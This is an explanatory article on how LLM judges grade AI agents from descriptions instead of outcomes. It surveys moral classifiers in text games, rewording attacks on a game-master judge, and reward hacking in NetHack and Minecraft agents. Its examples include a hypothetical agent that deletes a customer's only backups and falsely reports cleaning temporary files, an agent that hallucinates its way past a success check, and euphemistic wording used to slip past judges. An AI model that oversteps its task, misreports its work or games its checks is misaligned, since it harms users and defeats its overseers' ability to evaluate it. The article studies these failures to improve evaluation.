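# AI agents judged by descriptions of their actions instead of the consequences

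## What the judge of an agent can see

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a website or a company's database, to pursue a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to read and write language from huge amounts of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes working with little or no human oversight in its definition of an agent, so somebody has to check afterwards whether the agent did the job. Often a second LLM, called an LLM judge, does this by reading about the agent's run and grading it. Much of what the judge reads may come from the agent. If the grade depends more on that text than on what happened, the agent can raise its score by improving how it describes its work.

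Suppose a hosting company asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a customer's server without losing anything the customer needs. The agent opens a folder called "archive", finds files with names like "customer-db-nov30.backup", and deletes the whole folder, which held the customer's only backups. It then closes the ticket with a message that correctly reports 42 gigabytes free but falsely says it "cleaned up temporary files".

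### The record of a run

The trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed, reasoned, did and finally replied in one run. The reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. The end state is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a booking agent that may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome that counts is whether the database contains a reservation.

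A judge could get any of the following, alone or together:

| Part of the record | In the backup case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Command | an instruction to delete the folder "archive" | the agent, though the server carries out exactly this text |
| Agent's account | the chain of thought, and the message about temporary files | the agent |
| Environment's responses | the list of file names, then the new amount of free space | the server |
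| End state | 42 gigabytes free, no backups | an inspection of the server afterwards |

A judge's view is the information it receives about the agent's run, and views differ a good deal between judges. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares several judges of web agents. One receives the agent's thoughts and actions and a screenshot of the final page, while another receives a summary, written by a separate language model, of how the pages changed from step to step. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests six judges of smartphone agents. One gets only the last screen and a list of its elements, one gets every screenshot with the taps marked on it, and one works mainly from a text log. The simple judge designed for that paper does not receive the agent's reasoning by default.

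Even a complete trajectory can omit facts about the end state. *ProRe* (2025) describes agents that see only the part of an app that fits on the screen, so the record of the run lacks facts that a judge would need to tell success from failure. In one example, the agent saw only some of the event names it had to read and gave a wrong answer. The problem would be worse in the backup case if the agent had deleted the folder without listing it first. The trajectory would not show what the folder held, and an inspection of the server afterwards would show only that the folder was missing. The judge would need to know what was on the server before the deletion.

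### What the designer wants and what the agent gets

Grades matter more when they are used to train the agent. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a numerical reward, high for desirable outputs and low for undesirable ones. Behavior that earns high rewards becomes more common. An LLM judge can supply these rewards.

Here e is the end state of a run, and U(e) is how good the system's designer finds it. The judge's view is v, and the judge's score is J(v). The designer cares about U(e) but rewards the agent with J(v).

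Now compare two runs on the server. In run 1 the agent deletes real temporary files, frees 15 gigabytes and reports that it fell short of the target. Run 2 is the deletion of the backups. Any sane designer prefers run 1. A judge that reads only the closing message might give run 1 a score of 0.4 and run 2 a score of 0.9. In symbols:

U(e₁) > U(e₂), but J(v₁) < J(v₂).

The harm comes mainly from cases like this, where U and J rank runs differently. If the judge's scores serve as the reward, a judge that reverses the order will push the agent toward deleting backups. Adding 0.2 to every score does little damage because the runs stay in the same order.

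A judge also cannot distinguish runs that look identical to it, however capable it is. Suppose that in run 3 the agent frees 42 gigabytes by deleting real temporary files and sends the same closing message as in run 2. If the judge reads only the message, v₂ and v₃ are identical, so it has no basis for scoring the two runs differently. Mohammadi (2026) makes this point in *trajectory-judge* with a customer-service agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check, and sends the customer the same reply as in a flawless run. Using a stronger model as the judge would not help there, but showing the judge more of the run might. The formal theory of judges with partial information starts from the same observation.

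### Why judges read text at all

The obvious remedy is to ignore the descriptions and have a program check the end state. This works well for some tasks, where the program can run tests or look for a reservation. But somebody has to write a check for every task, which Wang and colleagues point out is hard to scale to new tasks and apps. A check can also be too narrow. Lù and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find a listing for a particular phone on a classifieds site and make an offer. A rule written around one listing may fail an agent that finds another, equally valid one. Other checks are too lenient. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) documents this for simulated robots that get credit for doing part of a task. In the backup case, a program that measured free disk space would give the agent a perfect score.

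For other tasks, nobody knows how to write an automatic check. Anthropic notes that what counts as comprehensive research depends on whether the client wanted a market scan or a scientific report. Training has the same problem, and there an LLM judges the work instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning with checkable answers has made models much better at reasoning but does not carry over easily to work whose quality a program cannot check directly.

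LLM judges cost far less than human annotators but do well only on some questions. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' runs on 305 computer tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total. LLM judges labeled the same tasks for a total of $10 to $250, depending on the model. The best judge came close to the human standard in telling whether the agent had completed a subgoal (94.3 against 97.6 on a measure of agreement that runs to 100). It was far worse at telling whether the subgoal was feasible in the first place (61.9 against 91.6), a difference that an average across the questions would hide.

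The last reason is that an agent can act wrongly without leaving any trace in the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reexamined runs on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. It found that between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark had scored as successes concealed a violation, such as a breach of company policy or an invented detail in a message to the customer. An LLM judge made these assessments, so the figures include any errors it made, although the team also reviewed 131 cases by hand. The method grades what the agent did separately from what it said about the rules.

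Such violations vary widely in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline run in which the agent correctly cancels two conflicting reservations and earns a perfect score. The paper's tool gives the run only 85 out of 100 because the agent made chatty remarks, wrote to the customer in the same message as it issued a command, and never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Many companies wouldn't mind the first two, but the missing confirmation is a risk because commands sometimes fail without an error message. The final database shows none of these violations. A designer who cares about them has to let U depend on the trajectory as well as the end state, and then something has to read the trajectory.

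### Three questions for every case

Experiments on this subject differ so much in their setup that their results are easy to mix up. Three questions help to keep them apart:

1. Who writes the description that the judge reads?
2. Could the judge check it against anything else in its view?
3. Does the verdict train the agent?

The agent may write the description itself, but the description may also come from the programmer who wrote a game's messages, another model that summarizes the run, or a researcher who rewrites the agent's words for an experiment. An agent that does not write the description cannot gain by wording it well, though it may still gain by choosing actions that trigger a favorable message.

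Whether a judge can check the agent's description depends on what the judge can see. In the backup case, it can't do this from the closing message alone, but the list of file names gives it everything it needs. If it sees the list and still passes the run, the fault lies with the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes passive judges, which decide on the material they receive, from judges that can gather evidence themselves, for example by querying the database.

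A misled judge produces a wrong number in a table of results. If its verdict also serves as the reward, training favors whatever kind of description earned the higher score, whether or not the agent intends to mislead. Claims about this effect of training are also the ones that most often go beyond the evidence. If a researcher rewrites an agent's report and the verdict flips, that shows how the judge responds to reports, but not what agents write on their own. A false report from an agent shows that agents sometimes write them, but researchers need to compare the agent before and after training to tell whether training against a judge taught it to do so.

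### Misleading descriptions, mistakes and tampering

A report can be false without being misleading in the sense used here. If the folder had been called "tmp", its files had had random names, and an employee had been storing backups there without telling anybody, the agent's message would have been just as false. But it would have been an honest mistake, because it would have fit everything the agent had observed. In the original case, the agent could see the file names, and its message contradicts them.

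This test compares the text with the evidence available to the agent. It does not show what, if anything, the agent was trying to achieve. Bengio and colleagues use the word deception only for systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, and one message about temporary files that fails the test is not enough to show that. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) similarly counts a chain of thought as unfaithful when it contradicts the observations, invents progress or misstates the user's task.

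Tampering differs from misleading description because it falsifies the evidence itself. If the agent fills the folder with empty files that have the same names as the old backups, a careful judge who looks at the folder may still get the wrong answer. The usual term reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure, covers both tampering and misleading descriptions. *Gaming the Judge* studies the effect of words alone. It uses web agents that cannot manipulate the environment and changes their reasoning while holding observations and actions fixed, so any change in the verdict comes from the reasoning text.

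### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge grades 20 runs of the server task. The agent did the job in 10 of them and deleted something the customer needed in the other 10. The judge passes 9 of the good runs and 3 of the bad ones.

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes as successes, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. Recall is the share of target cases that the judge finds. The same verdicts give a recall of 90% (9 out of 10) if the judge is looking for successes and 70% (7 out of 10) if it is looking for failures. When it is looking for failures, the one successful run it rejects is a false alarm. A recall figure therefore means little unless readers know which cases the judge was looking for. Recall for successes also means little without the false positive rate, because a judge that passes every run has perfect recall.

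If someone rewrites only the agent's reports on the 10 bad runs to make them sound more successful, and the judge then passes 7 of them, the false positive rate rises from 30% to 70% even though no files on the servers have changed.

Many judges give a score instead of a pass or a fail. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a score separates two groups. Google's developer documentation explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Say three good runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad runs score 0.6 and 0.3. The good run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one good and one bad run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what you would expect from random scores. If more favorable reports raise the bad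 runs' scores to 0.95 and 0.8, the good run scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC drops to about 0.17. A value below 0.5 means that U and J disagree, with the judge tending to score the bad runs above the good ones.

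## Text games in which a model judges the typed command

In a text game, also called interactive fiction, the player types commands such as "open door" and the game prints a few sentences about what happened. Since 2021, several research groups have trained agents to play such games while a second model judges whether the agent behaves decently. The earliest judges took as input only the command, or a sentence describing it, and not its effects in the game.

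Unlike the false closing message in the backup case, a typed command cannot misreport the action, because the game carries out exactly what the agent types. But the command can omit whatever makes the action harmful. "Go west," for example, does not indicate what lies to the west or whether the player has a legitimate reason to go there.

### Manners from a comic strip

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to finish a task while behaving "normatively", meaning as their society expects. To judge behavior, they used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The same four researchers had built it for an earlier paper, *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), using *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Gallant always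 behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label for each sentence. The group collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns so that they would not give the answer away, and trained classifiers on half of the sentences. The best classifier labeled 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 81.8% for twenty human participants.

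The classifier is meant for sentences such as "He finished his chores before playing", and game commands are much terser, so someone had to write a sentence for every action. Al Nahian and colleagues note that the phrasing of an action can strongly affect whether it counts as normative. Researchers who write the sentences could therefore bias the result unintentionally. To avoid this, the team recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The team gave the workers the setting, the character's role and the command, and they wrote how such a person would carry it out. For a shopper and the command "eat carrot", one worker wrote "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The team kept three sentences per action. In the main experiments, a program picked one of the three at random whenever it needed a description, so the agent had no influence on the wording.

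The team built three small worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good manners:

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can be kind or rude to teammates along the way. Neither is necessary for the task.
- In Superhero World, the player has to stop a bank robbery. Beating up an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favor and talking the robber into surrendering.
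- In Clerk World, a postal clerk earns rewards for stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps somebody, the reward for one form is lost.

The classifier produces two numbers for a sentence, L₊ for its confidence that the behavior is normative and L₋ for its confidence that it is not. The team tried three agents that use these numbers differently. GG-pos receives the game's reward multiplied by L₊. GG-mix receives the game's reward multiplied by (L₊ − L₋), which turns a reward into a punishment when L₋ is larger. GG-shaped receives the game's reward unchanged, but the program multiplies the agent's preference for each available action by (L₊ − L₋) just before the agent picks one. Using an outside signal to re-rank an agent's options in this way is called policy shaping.

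All three methods changed the agent's behavior, but not in every game. In Superhero World, an agent trained on the game's reward alone learned the violent shortcut, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route and GG-shaped took it more than half the time. In Playground World, about 40% of the actions that the team counted for GG-pos and GG-shaped were normative actions, which the ordinary agent had learned to skip. In Clerk World, only GG-shaped helped people to any extent, and doing so lowered its score to about 40% of the highest observed there.

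The team traced GG-shaped's inconsistent behavior in Superhero World to the wording of the action descriptions. The classifier mislabeled some of the sentences for peaceful actions, so the same action moved up or down the ranking depending on which sentence the program drew. To isolate this effect, the team trained GG-mix with one fixed set of sentences at a time. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of the intended label, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions. Only the sentences differed between the three cases, while the rooms, the game's rewards and the effects of every action stayed the same.

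The classifier's average scores show how weak its grip on these worlds was. Each row averages over the sentences that crowd workers wrote for the action:

| Action | Confidence that it is normative | Confidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
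| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

In these scores, annoying teammates ranks above joining them at the meeting, and walking south ranks below shooting somebody. The model's 90.8% accuracy on comic-strip sentences evidently did not carry over to the game. Part of the problem was that crowd workers often described shootings in neutral words but embellished dull commands like "go" and "wait". Using random crowd sentences protects an experiment from the researchers' bias, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to interpret them.

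### Twenty-five games with the harm marked in the code

Al Nahian and colleagues labeled actions by type, which works when there are a few dozen. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) worked on a much larger scale, with 25 adventure games by Infocom, the leading publisher of interactive fiction in the 1980s. The games' source code had recently resurfaced, and over six months a group of students read more than 400,000 lines of it and marked the places where something morally relevant happens. Each of the 3,712 annotations records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing is a 1, theft a 2 and murder a 3. A failed attempt is rated one step lower, so attempted theft is a 1.

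An annotation registers when a command causes the game to run one of the marked lines of code. The measure therefore depends on what happens in the game, not on how the player phrased the command. The games' own points can't replace the annotations because they often reward bad behavior. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral according to the annotations.

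The agent in these experiments, called CALM, uses a small language model, GPT-2, to propose commands that might make sense in the current situation. A second network estimates Q(c, a), the total future reward expected if the agent types command a in situation c. The agent then picks one of the proposals at random, giving those with a higher Q a better chance.

To this agent the team added what they call an artificial conscience. It is a language model, RoBERTa, trained on short descriptions of everyday behavior with moral labels. Its input is the word "I", the command and a full stop. If the agent is considering "go west", the classifier reads "I go west." and nothing else. It receives neither the description of the room nor the game's response, and it returns a score f(a) for how immoral the command seems. Policy shaping then changes the value of each command:

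Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The team set γ to 10, which is large enough to ban a flagged command in practice. They set τ to 0.39, the value at which the classifier flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a test set drawn from the games.

A scene from the circus mystery *Ballyhoo*, which the paper reproduces, shows what this does. The player stands in front of a blind guard and types "get glasses", an attempt to steal the guard's sunglasses. One step later the player types "go west" and ends up in a prop tent that is off limits. The annotations give both commands 1 point for harm to others. Now suppose that an agent in front of the guard is choosing between these two commands and "wait". The values of Q and f here are invented:

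| Command | Q | f | Q′ with the classifier | Q′ with the true annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get glasses | 2.6 | 0.55 | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| go west | 2.1 | 0.04 | 2.1 | −7.9 |
| wait | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

CALM makes the probability of each command proportional to e^Q. Without shaping, the agent attempts the theft 54% of the time, trespasses 33% of the time and waits 13% of the time. The classifier flags the theft but not the trespass, so the probability of theft drops to almost zero. The agent must still choose a command, and trespassing has the highest remaining value, so its probability rises to 71%. The expected harm of this step falls only from 0.87 to 0.71. With the true annotations in place of the classifier, the agent would wait more than 99.9% of the time.

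Better moral judgment would not fix this, because the judge gets the same text, "I go west.", whether the player is walking into an off-limits tent or down a public road. The same was true of runs 2 and 3 in the server example.

### The results and what explains them

The team started each agent at five points in each of the 25 games and let it type up to 100 commands per episode. The immorality score adds up the severity of all harm to others in an episode. For comparison, the team also tried reward shaping, which does not restrict which commands the agent can choose but subtracts 0.5 from its reward after every action judged immoral.

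| Source and use of the moral signal | Average immorality | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain CALM) | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, bans commands | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, acts through the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| True annotations, act through the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True annotations, ban commands | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier cut immorality by 39%, with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its own averages.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but about half of the average improvement comes from two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, where plain CALM's immorality was exceptionally high. All of these agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so the results cover only the scenes that a poor player reaches.

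The two agents differ in more than whether they can see a command's consequences, so that alone may not explain the difference between 1.90 and 0.13. The classifier was weak even at questions it could answer from the text. It scored only 63.4% on a hard set of questions about everyday morality, and its AUROC for picking out immoral commands in the games was 0.725. The other agent uses annotations that contain the annotators' own verdicts, so it knows the standard perfectly. It also tries out every proposed command at each step and sees the immediate effect before committing to one.

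Separating the two causes would require changing one at a time. The same classifier could read the game's response along with the command, or careful human readers could judge the commands alone. Hendrycks and colleagues did neither, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.77 points comes from each cause.

In *Zork I*, the player breaks into a house and takes things from it. The classifier hardly helped in this game, reducing immorality from 4.84 to 4.32, while the true annotations reduced it to 0.06. A command to take an object doesn't specify who owns it, so missing information may well explain much of the classifier's failure here. However, the paper doesn't list which commands the classifier missed, and *Zork I* is one of the classifier's worst cases.

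The comparison with reward shaping shows that how a designer applies the signal also matters a great deal. Using the annotations to ban commands gave 0.13, while using them to adjust the reward gave 1.26. A ban blocks a command before the agent can carry it out, whereas a penalty applies only afterwards, and a theft that earns one point in the game is still worth half a point after the deduction.

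Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless see a fundamental advantage in reward shaping. Because the reward comes after the action, it can take the consequences into account, and a judge sometimes needs them to tell whether the action was wrong. Their own classifier did not use this advantage, since the same model scored only the command in both setups. They suggest that future methods could combine the two approaches, which seems sensible. Policy shaping could stop commands that are recognizably bad from their text, while the reward would cover harm that only becomes visible afterwards. Another project pursued the reward half of this idea by using the messages that the dungeon game *NetHack* prints to reward an agent playing it.

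The annotations are also a less certain standard than the word "true" suggests. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 annotated moments from the games, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers agreed with the annotation on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. This is perhaps partly because the annotators marked an action as immoral if it had bad aspects, even if something else could outweigh them. For example, breaking a window counts against the player even if it prevents a disaster. A score of 0.13 means the agent avoided almost everything the annotators had marked, but a reasonable reader could dispute some of those marks.

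### Judges that also read the situation

The obvious improvement is to tell the judge about the agent's situation. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did this with GALAD, an agent that plays the same Infocom games. Their judge, Delphi, reads the game's recent text together with the command. Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations.

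GALAD uses the judge earlier in the process than the artificial conscience does. Before the agent plays at all, the team trains the part that proposes commands on transcripts of other games. Delphi first estimates the probability that each command in the transcripts is bad in its context, and the training gives each example a weight proportional to

1 − P(bad | c, a).

If Delphi assigns a 0.9 probability that a command is harmful, the example counts a tenth as much as one that is certainly harmless. The generator therefore learns to propose fewer commands that look harmful, so the agent rarely has to reject them.

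In their tests, GALAD had an average harm score of 1.26, against 1.48 for an agent with the older artificial conscience and 2.35 for plain CALM. (The match with the 1.26 in the table above is a coincidence, because these scores ignore severity and include harm to the player.) The paper claims a 25% reduction in harmful behavior, which holds for harm per percentage point of the game completed, but average harm fell by only 15%. Even this modest gain can't all be attributed to the added context, because the new judge was also far larger, had different training data, and was applied in a different way. A version of GALAD that banned commands using the true annotations scored 0.45, so much of GALAD's remaining harm was avoidable.

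A newer project got closer to what the true labels can achieve. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, worked with MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks actions from a menu. They trained a separate classifier for each of several types of bad behavior, such as killing or deception. Each classifier reads the scene together with the action, and on average they labeled 88.8% of test cases correctly. The agent's final choice follows a weighted average:

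π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_agent is the probability that the original, points-seeking agent would choose the action, and P_classifier is higher for actions that look less objectionable. The classifier has no influence when α is 0 and alone determines the choice when α is 1.

The paper measures violations on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100. For killing, the original agent scored 162, the agent under the classifier's full control scored 50, and an agent using the true labels scored 30. Across the ten types of violation, the classifiers closed between 55% and 87% of the gap between the original agent and the one with true labels. The classifier in *Jiminy Cricket* closed 41% of the corresponding gap.

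The difference is partly due to training and not only to the wider view, because these classifiers were trained on labels from other games in the same collection and so had practice with this kind of judgment. When the classifier had full control, the agent no longer pursued points, and its score fell from 29.7 to 11.9, about what random choices earn. Splitting control evenly between agent and classifier kept the score at 15.6 but left the average rate of violations at the random level. All of these judges assess a situation and a proposed action without seeing the outcome, so they have to guess what comes next.

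### Language-model agents in the same games

The CALM agent predates current language models, which play far better. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) gave the 25 Infocom games to LLM agents that write short reasoning before each command. The harm score still comes from the annotations in the source code, so no judge reads the reasoning or the command, and an agent gains nothing by sounding well-meaning.

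In *TextQuests*, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 37.8% of the games' milestones unaided and 70.0% with the official hint booklets, with harm scores of 17.2 and 21.8. These scores can't be compared with plain CALM's 3.13, because harm adds up over the run and the newer agents typed up to 500 commands instead of 100. With hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made almost the same progress, 60.4% and 61.4%, but their harm scores were 17.2 and 31.4. Much of the harm was evidently not necessary for winning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Each played only once per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

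The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has since made this harm score one of six tests in an index of model risk. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes it as a test of how likely a model is to take "intentionally harmful actions". The annotations don't support the word "intentionally", because an agent that wanders into the prop tent by accident gets the same point as one that knows it is trespassing. Scoring events in the code solves the problem of flattering descriptions, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate wrongs. Distinguishing them would require looking at what the agent knew, and perhaps reading its reasoning.

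### Has any agent learned to exploit the wording?

None of these experiments shows an agent learning to get past a judge by choosing its words. In most of them the agent could not choose its words, because crowd workers wrote the sentences in the three small worlds and game authors wrote the menus in MACHIAVELLI. The agents in *TextQuests* chose their own words, but nobody graded them.

The closest case is GG-mix in Superhero World with the unlucky set of sentences. Its reward depended on the classifier's verdicts, some of which were wrong because of phrasing, and the agent learned to follow them. This is good evidence that descriptions can shape what an agent learns to do, but not that the agent was misleading, since GG-mix couldn't choose how its actions were described.

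*Jiminy Cricket* and GALAD give an agent more room to avoid a bad judgment by rewording its command. Infocom games accept several words for the same action, so "carry" and "take" have the same effect. If the classifier flags one phrasing of a theft and misses another, the ban removes the first and the agent can still use the second. This can happen without any learning or intent. In GALAD, Delphi's scores train the part of the agent that writes the commands. If Delphi scores blunt wording as worse than bland wording for the same deed, the training will favor the bland wording.

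Both effects are possible, but neither paper tests for them. A researcher could compare the vocabulary of commands that trigger a harm annotation with and without the judge. If euphemisms became more common while the harm stayed the same, the agent would be getting around the judge. Average harm scores can't show this, because a theft counts the same however the command is worded.

### A game master that rules on what players type

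*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge against human players, who can choose their words. The judge is part of an automated game master for a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game in which players describe what their characters do. When a player types an action, the judge decides whether the rules and the situation allow it. If so, a second LLM narrates the result. The judge receives much more information than the artificial conscience does. Along with the player's text, it gets a description of the room, its contents and the current state of the game, so it can check a claim such as "the chest is next to me".

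Fooling the judge does more damage in *CriticaLLM* than it would in an Infocom game, where the code determines what a command does, however the player describes it. In *CriticaLLM*, an LLM writes the story based on the player's text, so a forbidden action that the judge allows becomes part of the game.

The team tested eleven ways to get the judge to allow a forbidden action. Some add pressure or flattery without changing the facts. Others lie about the rules, such as by citing a manual that supposedly lets players open certain chests from two squares away. One only rewords the action, so a player who may not open a door writes "I activate the access mechanism to the next room." For each way, the team wrote ten prompts and ran each prompt 20 times on four models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini. The judge usually refused the action, but results varied widely between models.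 Llama 3.3 allowed it much more often than Gemma 2, which is only about an eighth of its size. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might do better.

Players had a less favorable impression of the checks than the scripted tests suggest. Six of nine experienced players found them easy or fairly easy to get around. The sample is small, and the players reported impressions, while the scripted test results are counts of rulings. The difference may also arise because the scripted prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a player whose action fails is told what was wrong with it and can try again with different words.

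The judge also wrongly rejected some commands. It refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts have no physical body. It also stopped a female character from exploring the dungeon alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do so. In this second case, the verdict depended on a detail of the description that had nothing to do with the rules, even though the player had not been trying to influence the judge.

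## A NetHack agent rewarded through the game's messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had an LLM judge the text that the game *NetHack* prints after an action, whereas a moral classifier that reads "I go west." has to judge the action before anything happens. *NetHack* is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player fights monsters, collects items and tries to fetch an amulet from the lowest level. The game generates a new dungeon every time. On 10% to 20% of its screens it prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!"

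The agent in these experiments is a neural network that picks game commands and writes no text. Programmers wrote the messages, so the agent can only choose which ones it triggers.

### From messages to rewards

Many *NetHack* tasks give an agent few rewards to learn from, and an untrained agent may never earn a reward that comes only at a distant goal. Motif adds frequent small rewards for messages that sound like progress. An LLM would be too slow to read every message in a long training run, so Motif collects its preferences on a sample of messages in advance and trains a faster model to imitate them.

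To get the sample, the team trained ordinary agents on the game's score, recorded their games at many stages of training, and drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings. They then gave the messages from each pair to Llama 2, an open LLM that Meta released in 2023. They instructed it to recall what it knew about *NetHack*, analyze both messages, and pick the one that suggested better play, or neither. They also hinted that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs were good.

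Llama 2 saw only the messages. In one comparison, it preferred the more promising message, which mentioned a staircase up and an orc's helmet, to one that read "It's solid stone." One of its reasons was that a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon, but a staircase up leads in the other direction.

The next step was to train the reward model, which gives each message a score r. The scores of two messages imply a probability that the first is better:

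P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to Llama 2's choice. Suppose the two messages score 2 and 1, which gives the first a 73% chance. If Llama 2 chose the first, the loss is 0.31. If it chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. If it chose neither, the loss is the average of the losses for the two choices, which is smallest when both messages have the same score.

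Finally, the team turned the scores into rewards. A message with a score below the median earns nothing, because low scores are mostly noise. Any other message m earns

R(m) = r(m) / N³,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Without this discount, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armor and weapons that its limited set of commands did not allow it to use.

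The agent then learned by reinforcement learning, either from R alone or from a weighted sum of R and the game's own reward.

### Better play than the score itself produced

The agent trained only on messages scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score. Combining the two rewards worked even better. The hints in Llama 2's instructions helped, but the message reward worked well without them.

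The agents' behavior suggests why. The agent trained on the score rushed down the stairs, because new levels bring points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on messages killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Its reward also came earlier. Opening a door earns no points, but Llama 2 rated messages about opened doors highly because doors tend to lead somewhere useful, so the agent didn't have to discover for itself that opening doors helps later.

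The message reward also discouraged the agent from killing its pet, which most players would dislike. The player starts the game with the pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on messages did so in 33.4%, although this figure varied widely between training runs.

The rewards reacted to wording in ways that had little to do with good play. Klissarov and colleagues noticed Llama 2 tended to rank longer messages higher. When they told it to favor combat, "You miss the newt." became one of the messages that gained most in rank. These flaws did little harm to the intended effect, since the agent trained with this instruction killed 150% more monsters than one trained without it.

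### The oracle on the first level

The hardest task in the paper is to find the Oracle, a character located between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, and agents trained on the task reward alone made none. With the message reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later gave the figure as 40%.

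But the team found that the agent almost never went past the first level. It survived there, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse.

A hallucinating player in *NetHack* sees monsters under false appearances that keep changing, so a creature may look like a yeti on one turn and something else on the next. The agent normally attacked monsters, but while hallucinating it stayed close to one without fighting, even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the game displayed the monster as the Oracle. The program that checks for success then detected an Oracle nearby and declared the task complete.

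The trick fooled the success check, which is ordinary code in the NetHack Learning Environment, the version of the game that researchers use. Llama 2 had compared its pairs of messages before the agent's training began, and was not used to judge whether the agent had found the Oracle.

Like an LLM judge, that code depends on the information it receives. It checked what the characters near the agent appeared to be on a display that could be wrong. In the end state, the agent was actually standing next to some other monster, and the real Oracle was several levels below. A program that checks the end state is therefore only as reliable as its access to that state.

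The game produced the misleading description, and the agent only created the conditions for it. This is closer to tampering than to a false report, because eating the corpse corrupted the evidence the check relied on. The experiment doesn't show that the agent had any notion of deceiving the check, since training would have reinforced the behavior either way.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a *Minecraft* agent that OpenAI trained. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item shows up in the inventory although the player never crafted it. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item. The agent learned to collect rewards for crafting tables it couldn't use, which kept it from making the tools that require a real one.

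### Whether the combination was to blame

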